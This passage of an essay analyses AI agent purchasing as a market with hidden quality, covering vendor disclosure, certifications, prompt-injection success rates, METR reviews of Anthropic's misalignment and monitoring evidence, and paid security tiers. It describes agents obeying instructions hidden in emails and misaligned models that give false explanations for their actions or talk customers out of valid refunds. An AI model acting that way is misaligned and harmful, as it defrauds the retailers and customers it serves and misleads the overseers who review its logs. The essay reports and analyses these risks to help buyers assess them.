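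Akerlof's article ends with institutions that can keep a market with hidden quality from collapsing, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A brand name lets customers retaliate against a disappointing product by no longer buying it. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler later built a formal model of how the threat of losing repeat sales can deter cheating. AI agents are usually sold by subscription, so a vendor that cheats its customers risks losing years of renewals.

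Customers can only punish a vendor at renewal for failures they notice. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested several remedies for this problem in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether each buyer needed an expensive service or a cheap one, as a mechanic would, but buyers didn't. The experiment had 16 versions, which varied whether sellers had to provide a service that solved the buyer's problem (liability), whether buyers could check which service they had received, whether buyers could recognise sellers from earlier rounds, and whether sellers competed.

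In the 2011 experiment, liability made the market work much better. Letting buyers recognise sellers had little effect, and competition lowered prices but didn't improve efficiency unless sellers were liable. Earlier experiments with experience goods had found that reputation did help. If the same pattern holds for agents, the prospect of renewal should encourage vendors to prevent duplicate refunds but do little about misalignment. Participants in the experiment found out whether the service had solved their problem, but a retailer with a misaligned agent might not. This would also weaken liability outside the laboratory, because somebody has to discover the harm before they can claim for it.

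Warranties could work even when failures are rare. Suppose the unsafe agent's extra loss of 60 a year comes from a 1% chance of losing 6,000, and the safe agent has no such risk. A vendor that promised to repay the whole loss could charge 100. A safe vendor would pay out nothing and earn its usual 20. An unsafe vendor would gain nothing by copying the promise, because it would expect to pay out 60 a year and earn 10, the same as if it sold its agent honestly for 40.

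But vendors' contracts usually cap their liability at about a year's fees. With a cap of 100, the unsafe vendor expects to pay out only 1 a year, so it can make the same promise as a safe vendor at almost no cost. Buyers then can't use the promise to tell which vendor is safe. Even a vendor that trusts its agent may have good reason to keep the cap, because customers set the agent's permissions and would have less reason to restrict them if the vendor covered every loss. Dranove and Jin add that warranties are uncommon for professional services, whose quality customers find hard to judge even afterwards.

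Expert buyers weaken Akerlof's second premise. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors can presumably tell when they don't need an operation. A bank with its own security testers may have a similar advantage over a small retailer when it buys an agent. If a vendor sells everyone the same product, the small retailer also benefits from the bank's demands.

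This is probably the best reason to doubt that agents as a whole are a lemons market. It applies mainly to security and reliability, which a company's own staff can test. Those tests go out of date if the vendor changes the model behind the agent. Expertise also affects the purchase only if the experts have a say in it, and security staff seem to be taking part in fewer software decisions.

### An experiment with good and bad AI systems

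Erlei and colleagues ran what they describe as the first experiment on how hidden quality affects people's use of AI. Each of the 330 online participants completed ten rounds of each of three tasks: judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. In every round, they could decide themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15%. The researchers expected unaided people to be right about 55% of the time.

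The pool contained three, six or nine lemons. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy label. The label was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons, which represented systems that do well on tests but badly in real use. Each combination of lemon count and disclosure level had a group of 50 people, making six groups. Another 30 people faced nine lemons with full disclosure, so they knew which one system was good. Participants chose from a new pool each round, so they couldn't find a good system and stick with it.

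Without labels, people chose lemons about as often as chance would predict. They learned little about the market, although they found out after every decision whether it had been right. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were three, and underestimated it when there were six or nine. With nine lemons, participants with and without labels still delegated about a third of their decisions, even though a system picked at random from that pool would have been right less than a quarter of the time.

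The accuracy labels had little effect on how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Good systems among those with a high label | Effect of labels on the odds of picking a lemon | Extra coins earned per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 8 | 91% lower | 36 |
| 6 | 4 of 6 | 60% lower | 24 |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 55% lower | 8 (not statistically significant) |

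A correct decision earned 30 coins, so with three lemons the labels were worth slightly more than one extra correct decision in ten. They also almost entirely offset an increase from three lemons to six. With nine lemons, three of the four systems labeled high were bad, and the labels were much less useful.

Full disclosure raised earnings by 91 coins per task compared with no disclosure. Yet participants with full disclosure delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them an average of 147 coins over the experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could have expected from delegating everything. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons, but didn't test them.

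The result for imperfect labels is encouraging for safer vendors. Suppose 40% of the agents in the running example are safe. Without labels, buyers would offer 64 for an agent, and safe vendors would leave because a safe agent costs 80 to supply. A label as accurate as the one in the experiment would go to all the safe agents and a third of the unsafe ones, so two-thirds of the labelled agents would be safe. Buyers would then offer 80 for a labelled agent, just enough to cover the cost of a safe one. The experiment used a fixed price and a fixed number of lemons, so it couldn't show whether this would happen.

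The experiment also defined quality as accuracy and the ability to cope with new data, not as safety. Erlei and colleagues warn that if lemons were defined by safety or fairness, users might underestimate the risks even with full disclosure. Participants also knew how often a lemon would get a high label, whereas a company assessing a vendor's safety claims doesn't know how often unsafe products are presented as safe.

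Corporate buyers differ from these participants in ways that could change the result in either direction. A company can run its own tests and has far more at stake than someone earning ten pence per correct answer, so it might make better use of a label. But a head of customer service who wants faster refunds may care little about a safety label, and a company that chooses badly may be stuck with the agent for three years instead of one round. The participants also had much better feedback than most companies will get, because they learned within moments whether each choice had been right.

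## What a buyer can learn about an agent's safety before signing

A company choosing a refund agent can look at the vendor's safety documents, auditors' certificates, specialists' reviews and the results of its own trials, but it has no accuracy label like the ones in that experiment. Each of these sources is less useful the more often an unsafe agent would look just as good on it.

### What vendors publish

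Most agent vendors publish little about safety. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues used AI models with web search to find 95 candidates, and kept 30. Each agent had to work with little oversight, be publicly available, be usable without programming skills and suit general tasks. It also had to be prominent, which meant that it attracted enough web searches or open-source followers, that its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or that its developer belonged to one of several industry safety groups or a transparency index. Requiring agents to suit general tasks excluded those that only review contracts, for example, so the results may not hold for specialised products.

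The researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent in public documents, websites and demonstrations, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They gave the developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

| What the researchers found in public | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information about testing by outsiders | 23 |
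| Documented testing by outsiders | 3 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only on its model | 4 |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |

Four agents had their own safety reports and three had documented outside testing, but none of these was an enterprise platform of the kind a retailer would use to build a refund agent. The researchers found no public information on 66% of the safety items for the 13 enterprise agents, compared with 44% for chat-based agents. Enterprise vendors mostly treated safety as a matter of compliance and data security. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, underwent a penetration test, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

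A serious customer can often see more than the Index could count, because vendors share some documents only under a confidentiality agreement. But buyers usually draw up their shortlists before that stage, and private documents in different formats are hard to compare. Buyers also can't infer much about which agents are worse from a developer's silence, since 25 of the 30 developers disclose no internal safety results.

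Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) had already found in the first edition of *The AI Agent Index* that developers described their agents' capabilities in detail but said much less about safety. The second edition used different selection rules, so comparing the two editions doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

### What a prompt-injection score measures

The security scores that vendors publish can depend heavily on the test conditions, including the software around the model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported testing an agent that operates the Chrome web browser on 123 cases covering 29 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, and said that this still left a meaningful risk. These figures are too old to rank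 the agents on sale in late 2026.

They also don't specify how many tries an attacker gets. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a fraudster who sends 100 emails has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If 1% is instead the chance that an attacker succeeds within 100 tries, the agent is far safer. A buyer needs to know whether a percentage refers to one attempt or a series of attempts.

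Public competitions give attackers more freedom. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents. More than 60,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. The paper reports little connection between an agent's resistance and the size or capability of its model, so a buyer can't assume that the most capable model is also the most resistant to attack.

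Even a good test of a model may not predict how the retailer's own agent will behave. The test might place hidden instructions on web pages, while the retailer's agent reads emails and attachments. The retailer might instruct the agent to keep customers happy, which could make it easier to manipulate. The platform might filter out suspicious text before it reaches the model, or add a memory that can carry a malicious instruction from one case to the next.

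An agent with a lower attack success rate can still lose more money if its permissions are broader. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed against one agent, but a $50 limit caps each loss. Only 0.5% succeed against another agent, but it has no limit and each successful attack takes $900. The expected loss per attack is $1 for the first agent and $4.50 for the second.

Staufer and colleagues warn that documents covering only the model may give buyers false assurance. OpenAI controls the model and the scaffolding of its ChatGPT Agent, so it can test something close to the finished product. An agent built on an enterprise platform isn't finished until the customer connects its own data and tools. The vendor can test typical configurations, but only the customer, or someone working for it, can test the customer's own configuration.

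### What questionnaires and certificates examine

In most purchases the security team relies on documents that say even less about the agent's behaviour. To judge them, it helps to ask who else could have obtained the same document. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

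P(certificate | safe) > P(certificate | unsafe).

A certificate is evidence that an agent is safe only if safe agents are more likely to have one than unsafe agents. The size of the gap matters too. Suppose half of all agents are safe. If 80% of safe agents and 60% of unsafe ones have a certificate, then 57% of certified agents are safe, which is hardly better than choosing at random. If only 10% of unsafe agents have one, 89% of certified agents are safe.

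| Document | What it examines | What it leaves out | Would an unsafe vendor find it harder to obtain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | The vendor's own account of its practices | Whether the account is true, unless the buyer checks | Barely, unless false answers breach the contract |
| SOC 2 report | Controls over systems and customer data | Usually, how the agent responds to attacks or makes decisions | Yes for poor data security, if the auditor is strict |
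| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI risks | Any required level of safety in a particular agent | Somewhat, if it lacks working procedures |
| FedRAMP authorisation | Security of a cloud service that US agencies use | Most of the model's behaviour | Yes for insecure infrastructure |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls and technical tests specific to agents | The buyer's own setup, and attacks outside the tests | Probably, if the tests are demanding |

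If a questionnaire asks only whether a vendor tests for prompt injection, a vendor that spent one afternoon on it and a vendor with a full-time team can both truthfully answer yes. A buyer could tell them apart more easily by asking how many attacks the vendor tried, what share succeeded and when it last tested. The answers are more credible if the contract makes the vendor liable for false ones.

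SOC 2, the usual certificate for business software, is strictly a report by a certified public accountant. The accountant examines a company's controls, which are the procedures and technical measures that protect its systems and data. The report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over several months. For the refund agent's vendor, the accountant might check that former employees lose their access and that someone reviews software changes before release. A vendor could do all of this properly and still sell an agent that obeys instructions hidden in white text.

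ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires a company to assign responsibility for AI, assess its risks and effects, and keep improving its procedures. Certification covers this management system rather than a product, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate. A vendor could therefore be certified after documenting the risk of prompt injection and judging it acceptable.

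FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services. An independent assessor checks a long list of security controls, and monitoring continues after approval. The process has often taken vendors many months and cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Approval is a good signal only if an unsafe vendor would have to spend much more than a safe one to pass. A high total cost isn't enough, because a safe start-up may find it harder to afford than a careless large company. A vendor with insecure infrastructure could have to spend a lot more to pass, but a vendor whose model makes bad decisions about refunds would probably have to spend very little more.

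AIUC-1 comes closest to covering what the retailer wants to know. Its rules cover agents specifically and call for repeated outside tests for problems such as false statements, unsafe use of tools and vulnerability to manipulation. The certifier also ties the standard to insurance, which should discourage lax certification to the extent that the people setting the standard share in the losses. The standard only appeared in 2025, so it is too early to know whether certified agents cause less harm. Its tests also can't cover every combination of permissions a customer might choose.

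Older certificates such as SOC 2 now do little to distinguish vendors. Staufer and colleagues found a documented compliance standard for all but five of the 30 agents. A buyer can rule out a vendor that lacks a certificate, but it can't use SOC 2 to choose between two vendors that both have it.

### When the worse sellers seek the certificate

A certificate can also be more common among bad sellers than good ones. Edelman found this with TRUSTe, the best-known seller of privacy seals to websites in the 2000s. He compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, with ratings of about half a million popular sites by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor tested sites automatically, giving each web form a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed and installing downloadable programs on virtual computers to look for spyware.

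| Seal | Certified sites in the sample | Untrustworthy sites among those with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among those without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

An untrustworthy site was about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the TRUSTe seal. This held after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity and type. It also held among just the sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Sites certified by BBBOnLine did better, but only three of them failed, and the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant.

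TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had needed to change something first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman's numbers. TRUSTe's rules were mostly about disclosing how a site used personal information, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. A shopper who saw the seal probably took it to mean something broader. A company that takes SOC 2 as proof that an agent is safe makes a similar mistake.

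TRUSTe also had little financial reason to be strict. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and earned nothing from those it turned away. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years.

Edelman suggests that sites kept paying for such an uninformative seal because shoppers are slow to learn to ignore it, which lets a certifier keep benefiting from the reputation of its first members. The membership records fit this. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe certified in January 1998 counted as untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 on its list in January 2006 did. The comparison is imperfect because Edelman had to judge the sites' earlier behaviour by their later behaviour. Even so, a good record among the first companies to earn a new certificate such as AIUC-1 may partly reflect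 who applied first.

The stricter seal, BBBOnLine, attracted few sites. It checked applicants in more detail, built up a backlog and had issued only 631 privacy certificates by the time of the study. It later closed the programme to new applicants, apparently because of this low uptake. Certifiers can face the same problem as agent vendors, in that careful work costs more and the people relying on it may not see the difference.

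### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that helped companies prepare for SOC 2 reports and other compliance checks. In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous former client, accused the company of inventing evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply approved them. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* repeats an allegation that 493 of 494 reports contained identical text. That figure comes from the accuser's side, and Captain Compliance also sells compliance services.

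Delve's founders deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April they blamed "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). They said the anonymous author used fabricated claims and selective screenshots. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that Delve also said customers choose their own auditors. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

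The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, posted a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It promised to act against members who had broken professional standards and to help regulators deal with unlicensed auditors. The notice was still up in June 2026 and announced no findings, so the allegations should not count as established.

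The doubts about SOC 2 would remain even if Delve were cleared. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published before the accusations, describes dozens of software vendors that promise results in weeks or even hours. Some refer clients to small accounting firms that sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described reports that were identical apart from the client's logo. The accountants quoted have an interest in criticising these cheaper firms because they compete with them, but their professional body shares the concern.

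The AICPA has changed how it checks its members' work. Accounting firms review one another, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough, since a copied report can look fine on its own. When reviewers see warning signs such as unrealistic timelines, they may now check about five reports from different partners for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. The AICPA also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early in the process, starting in June 2026.

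The vendor chooses and pays the accountant who writes its SOC 2 report, a weakness Anderson also described in official security evaluations. If buyers treat all reports alike, an unsafe vendor can get the same credit as a safe one by choosing a lenient accountant.

A knowledgeable buyer can look up the peer-review results of the accounting firm that issued a vendor's SOC 2 report, check whether the report describes the actual product, and see whether the accountant tested the controls or mainly asked the vendor about them. Many buyers don't make these checks. Clarence Chio, chief executive of the software company Coverbase, writes that once a vendor hands over a SOC 2 report, everyone relaxes and moves on. IANS warns that if a report turns out to be flawed, the companies that relied on it may face liability.

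### Reviewers with access to the developer's secrets

A buyer can learn little from any of these certificates about whether the underlying model might pursue aims of its own. The best outside evidence comes from specialists who examine the model developers, such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI and has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models.

Much of the relevant evidence isn't public. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it could use the public report, outside research, its own measurements of the model, and material that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Developers can have good reasons for withholding evidence, since details of a monitoring system might help someone evade it. But a retailer considering an agent built on Claude has less evidence than METR had.

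Outside reviewers with access may still disagree with the developer. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR also assessed changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version, so outside review can apparently improve what a developer publishes.

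The review most relevant to misalignment is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's best guess was that "low" was right as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a buyer who read only that version would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

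Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outsiders more access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees', and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

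Hosting such assessors is probably a better signal than a questionnaire, because a developer with something to hide has more to fear from the assessors. But it doesn't help much in choosing between Claude and GPT, since the developers of both now do it. The assessors also don't examine the agent that the retailer would deploy. Their reports mostly concern catastrophic risks, and a model that poses little risk of catastrophe could still mishandle refunds.

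If METR can't confidently rule out misalignment even with access to unpublished evidence, a retailer won't be able to in a four-week trial, and the retailer should distrust any vendor that offers certainty. Reassurance based on a model's limited capabilities may also stop being valid during a three-year contract, as the vendor replaces the model with a stronger one. A sensible buyer would therefore limit what any agent can do, whichever model it uses. Those limits reduce the damage an agent can cause but do little to reward the developer with the better-aligned model.

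Buyers also risk penalising disclosure if their procurement teams count criticisms without asking which developers submitted to scrutiny. Anthropic allowed an expert to examine its evidence, so its critics can quote that expert calling the evidence inadequate. A developer that published nothing and let nobody examine its evidence would give critics no such assessment to quote.

### What buyers can test for themselves

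Buyers can also examine an agent themselves by running a pilot with their own data, hiring people to attack the agent and reading the logs. Unlike a certificate or a model's score, these methods cover the finished agent with the buyer's own tools and permissions. They are the best reason to think that at least some buyers meet the second condition.

A pilot is good at revealing common mistakes. If the retailer gives an agent 800 refund requests and finds no duplicate payments, it can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.4%. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of error-free cases. The retailer would need about 30,000 error-free cases to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent with a 1% error rate from one with a 2% rate, using a standard statistical test, it would need about 2,300 cases for each agent. A large retailer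 might handle that many in a day, but a small one could take a year.

The pilot also has to resemble normal use. Staff may watch the agent more closely than they will later, or leave out difficult cases. Few real attackers are likely to target the agent during a four-week pilot, so it can look secure only because nobody has tried to fool it.

Hired testers solve that last problem by attacking the agent on purpose. They can put hidden instructions in an email, see whether the agent calls the refund tool and check whether the $50 limit holds. If skilled attackers can break nearly every agent within 100 attempts, the testers may well break both finalists. The retailer would then have to compare how many attempts each attack took and how much damage it did.

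Logs help with both kinds of test, if the vendor provides them. Staufer and colleagues found detailed records of actions with visible reasoning for 10 of the 30 agents, and summaries of the reasoning for another six. For many enterprise agents, public documents didn't make clear whether a customer could monitor individual runs. The retailer should ask about this before signing, and check that the log records the actual refund as well as the model's explanation for it. The payment record would still be accurate if a misaligned model gave a false explanation.

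The cost of testing favours large buyers because it doesn't grow much with the size of the company. Suppose two agents cost the same, and choosing the safer one would save a retailer $60,000 a year, as in the earlier example. Without evidence, the retailer has an even chance of choosing correctly, so perfect information would be worth $30,000 a year on average, or $90,000 over a three-year contract. If testing both agents cost $80,000, it would be barely worthwhile. The same tests wouldn't be worthwhile for a retailer with a tenth as much at stake, which would gain only $9,000, but a bank with ten times as much at stake would gain $900,000 and could afford to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model. Real tests are imperfect, so they are worth somewhat less than these figures.

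| Kind of safety | What a buyer's own checks can reveal | Who can realistically afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions and approval rules | Whether limits work in a demonstration | Almost any buyer |
| Reliability | Common errors, but not very rare ones | Buyers with enough cases to run a useful trial |
| Resistance to attack | Specific weaknesses in the buyer's own setup | Mostly large or heavily regulated buyers |
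| Misalignment | Some harmful results, but not the absence of hidden aims | No buyer can settle it alone |

Smaller companies could share the cost of testing through a trade association or a common testing firm. Shared tests would work best for measuring reliability and for trying attacks on standard configurations, but each company would still need to check its own permissions. Some software contracts restrict security testing or the publication of results, so the retailer should check for these terms before it signs.

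An ordinary company may be able to detect even misalignment. To learn whether the agent talks customers out of valid claims, the retailer could have an employee reread 200 randomly chosen cases from the trial, which would take 50 hours at 15 minutes each. The sample would almost certainly include an example if the agent did this in 3% of cases, but would have only about a 10% chance of including one if it did so in one case in 2,000. A fairly small retailer could afford this check, but it would have to choose to look for an error that saves it money.

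## Security features sold as paid extras

A retailer that wants to check its agent's work needs records of what the agent did, and those records may come only with a more expensive plan, called a paid tier. Business software vendors have long put logs, access controls and monitoring in paid tiers. Buyers can see these features on a price list, try them in a demonstration and decide whether they are worth the money, so vendors avoid many of the problems of selling quality that buyers can't see.

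A product can also be safer because of how its maker built it. It may have fewer flaws, or default settings that block an attack before the customer configures anything. The refund agent has built-in safety if its model ignores instructions hidden in an email. A log that records when the agent follows such instructions is a safety feature. The retailer can check whether a plan includes the log, but it can't easily check how well the model resists hidden instructions.

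### Why protection can pay better than prevention

Suppose a flaw in an agent costs each of a vendor's 10,000 customers an average of $1,000 a year. The vendor could remove the flaw for $2 million a year, a fifth of what the flaw costs customers. But if customers can't tell that the flaw is gone, they won't pay more, and the vendor loses the $2 million.

The vendor could instead sell a monitoring add-on that catches attacks early and cuts each customer's loss to $400. At $500 a year, the add-on leaves each customer $100 better off. If everyone buys it and it costs $1 million to run, the vendor makes a $4 million profit. Customers spend or lose $900 each, $9 million in all, because of a flaw that the vendor could have removed for $2 million. The vendor also has less reason to remove the flaw, because it would lose the add-on's profit on top of paying for the fix.

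Real add-ons aren't this closely tied to one flaw. They also detect stolen passwords, careless settings and attacks on other vendors' software, so a vendor that fixes its own product still has something to sell. A vendor can also lose customers because of a serious breach. But the incentive still matters if a vendor assigns its engineers to the work that brings in money, even if it never leaves flaws in deliberately.

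Old, preventable flaws remain common. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 41.5% of the entries belong to types that have appeared on a list of the 25 worst software weaknesses nearly every year since 2019. Three of today's ten most common types fit a 2007 definition of "unforgivable" flaws, which are well-documented mistakes that leave an obvious route for a trivial attack.

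CISA blames software makers' organisational culture. One would expect this pattern if built-in safety earns software makers little, but the pattern doesn't show that sales of security products are the reason. Old code is expensive to rewrite, and attackers look for easy targets, so the flaws they prefer are bound to be over-represented in the catalogue.

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who used to run CISA's campaign for safer software, argue more broadly in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (2026) that the industry's incentives reward speed to market over customers' safety. They accept that customers should install updates faster and tighten their settings, but object that this advice makes customers work ever harder to deal with the consequences of defects they didn't create.

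### Versioning and damaged goods

Economists use the term "versioning" for selling several versions of a product at different prices. A vendor usually can't tell how much each customer would pay, but it can offer a cheap version and an expensive one and let customers choose. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the cheap version is often the full product with some features switched off.

Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee studied an extreme form of this in their 1996 paper *Damaged Goods*. One of their examples was a cheaper IBM laser printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten because IBM had made it pause. The slower printer cost no less to make. IBM slowed it down to sell to customers with less money without cutting the price for everyone else.

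To see who gains from this, take a vendor that can include a log in its software at no cost. The software is worth these amounts a year to its customers, in thousands of dollars:

| Customer | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Large company | 100 | 60 |
| Small company | 40 | 35 |

If there is one small company for every large one, a vendor with a single version will charge 100 and sell only to the large company, because selling to both at 40 would bring in 80. With two versions, it can charge 73 for the full product and 34 for the one without the log. The large company still prefers the full product because it gains 27 from buying it and would gain 26 from the cheaper one. The vendor earns 107 instead of 100, the large company pays 27 less, and the small company gets software it would otherwise go without. Deneckere and McAfee proved that damaging a product can benefit everyone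 in this way.

If there are three small companies for every large one, a vendor selling a single version would now charge everyone 40 and earn 160, and every customer would have the log. Selling two versions at the same prices as before earns 175, so the vendor withholds the log from the small companies. The large company pays 33 more than it would for the single version. The total value of the software to its users falls from 220 to 205, although the log costs nothing to provide.

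Withholding a feature therefore tends to help when the vendor would otherwise have priced out small customers, and tends to do harm when the vendor would have sold them the full product anyway.

In the second case the small companies don't lose out, because they pay 6 less for software that is worth 5 less to them. But this holds only if they know what the log is worth, which is harder to judge than the value of printing speed. A company that has never had a breach may badly underestimate it. The company will also ignore losses that fall on others, for example if an attacker stays unnoticed in its systems for months and uses them to reach its suppliers. The less a customer values a security feature, the less the vendor has to cut the price when removing it.

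### Single sign-on and the small business

Single sign-on lets employees use one login for many applications, with a central service confirming their identity to each one. Employees have fewer passwords to reuse or lose, and when someone leaves, the company can close one account instead of dozens. The central service becomes an attractive target for attackers, as a 2023 breach at the sign-on company Okta showed, but security analysts generally think the benefits outweigh that risk.

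Few small businesses use single sign-on, and CISA's *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) examines why. CISA chose vendors from a Gartner market ranking, its own contacts and market research, and asked them to suggest others. It then held focus groups and individual discussions with vendors, network auditors, companies that run IT for others, non-profits, and small and medium-sized businesses that had adopted single sign-on or were considering it. It stopped when further conversations produced nothing new.

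Customers complained of an "SSO tax" because software vendors often include single sign-on (SSO) only in a premium tier. That tier costs more per user and may require a minimum number of users, or seats. The minimum can matter more than the price per user. For example, a shop with 12 employees might pay $10 each per month for a basic plan, or $120 in total. If the premium plan costs $18 per seat and has a minimum of 25 seats, the shop would pay $450 a month, or $37.50 for each person who uses the software. Customers also said they had to pay for other premium features they didn't want.

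Vendors thought the price of single sign-on was justified, telling CISA that bundles lower the overall cost and that tiers suit different budgets. They also said their guides were good enough for customers to set it up themselves. They often described single sign-on as a minimum standard for companies of any size, which is hard to reconcile with selling it as a premium feature.

Part of the explanation may be that the study doesn't always separate two kinds of business. Companies that sell sign-on services gain when more customers adopt them. Application vendors that charge more to connect to such a service use the connection to identify customers who can afford an enterprise plan. This works well because large companies can hardly operate without single sign-on.

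Price was one of several obstacles. Even technically skilled customers reported that instructions were incomplete or inaccurate and that they had to ask for support repeatedly. Some businesses had old systems that couldn't work with single sign-on, and many had nobody with the time to install it. Customers also tended to put off dealing with the problems it solves until they had an incident. That supports the worry that small businesses undervalue security features, and means many would not use single sign-on even if it were free.

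CISA recommended that vendors separate single sign-on from premium bundles, relax minimum seat requirements, and let IT providers pool licences across several small clients. It accepted that bundling is a recognised way to capture more of what customers are willing to pay, but argued that vendors shouldn't use essential security to sell extras.

The study is better evidence of what customers resent than of how much harm the pricing does. Its participants were volunteers, and CISA warned that the findings don't generalise to all small businesses. The study gave no sample size and no vendor's prices, so it can't show whether vendors would respond to unbundling by raising the price of the basic plan, which could make it too expensive for some small customers.

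### The log that exposed the Exchange Online intrusion

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading users' email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

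When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a 2016 signing key and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it work for business accounts too. The group could therefore get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox.

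Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but it was still replacing keys of this type by hand, and it stopped replacing them that year after the process was linked to a major outage. It had no system to warn staff that an old key was still active. The Board found that other large cloud providers had safeguards that Microsoft lacked, and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred".

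The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June 2023 its security team noticed unusual access to the department's email, and the next day the team received several alerts from a rule it had written and nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi. The rule checked a log of mailbox access, called MailItemsAccessed, for unusual application behaviour. The log was available only to customers with Microsoft's premium auditing product, which the State Department had bought as part of its G5 licence.

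The State Department alerted Microsoft that day. Microsoft's investigation found that the group had broken into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Organisations without the premium licence had much more trouble finding out what had happened. The Commerce Department learned of its breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for the department, but couldn't supply past records because it had never collected them for customers on cheaper licences. Microsoft initially reported that the group had accessed Commerce's data on 21 June, but audit logs it provided later showed that the group had first got in on 6 June. British victims also lacked the premium log, which made it harder for the UK's National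 Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

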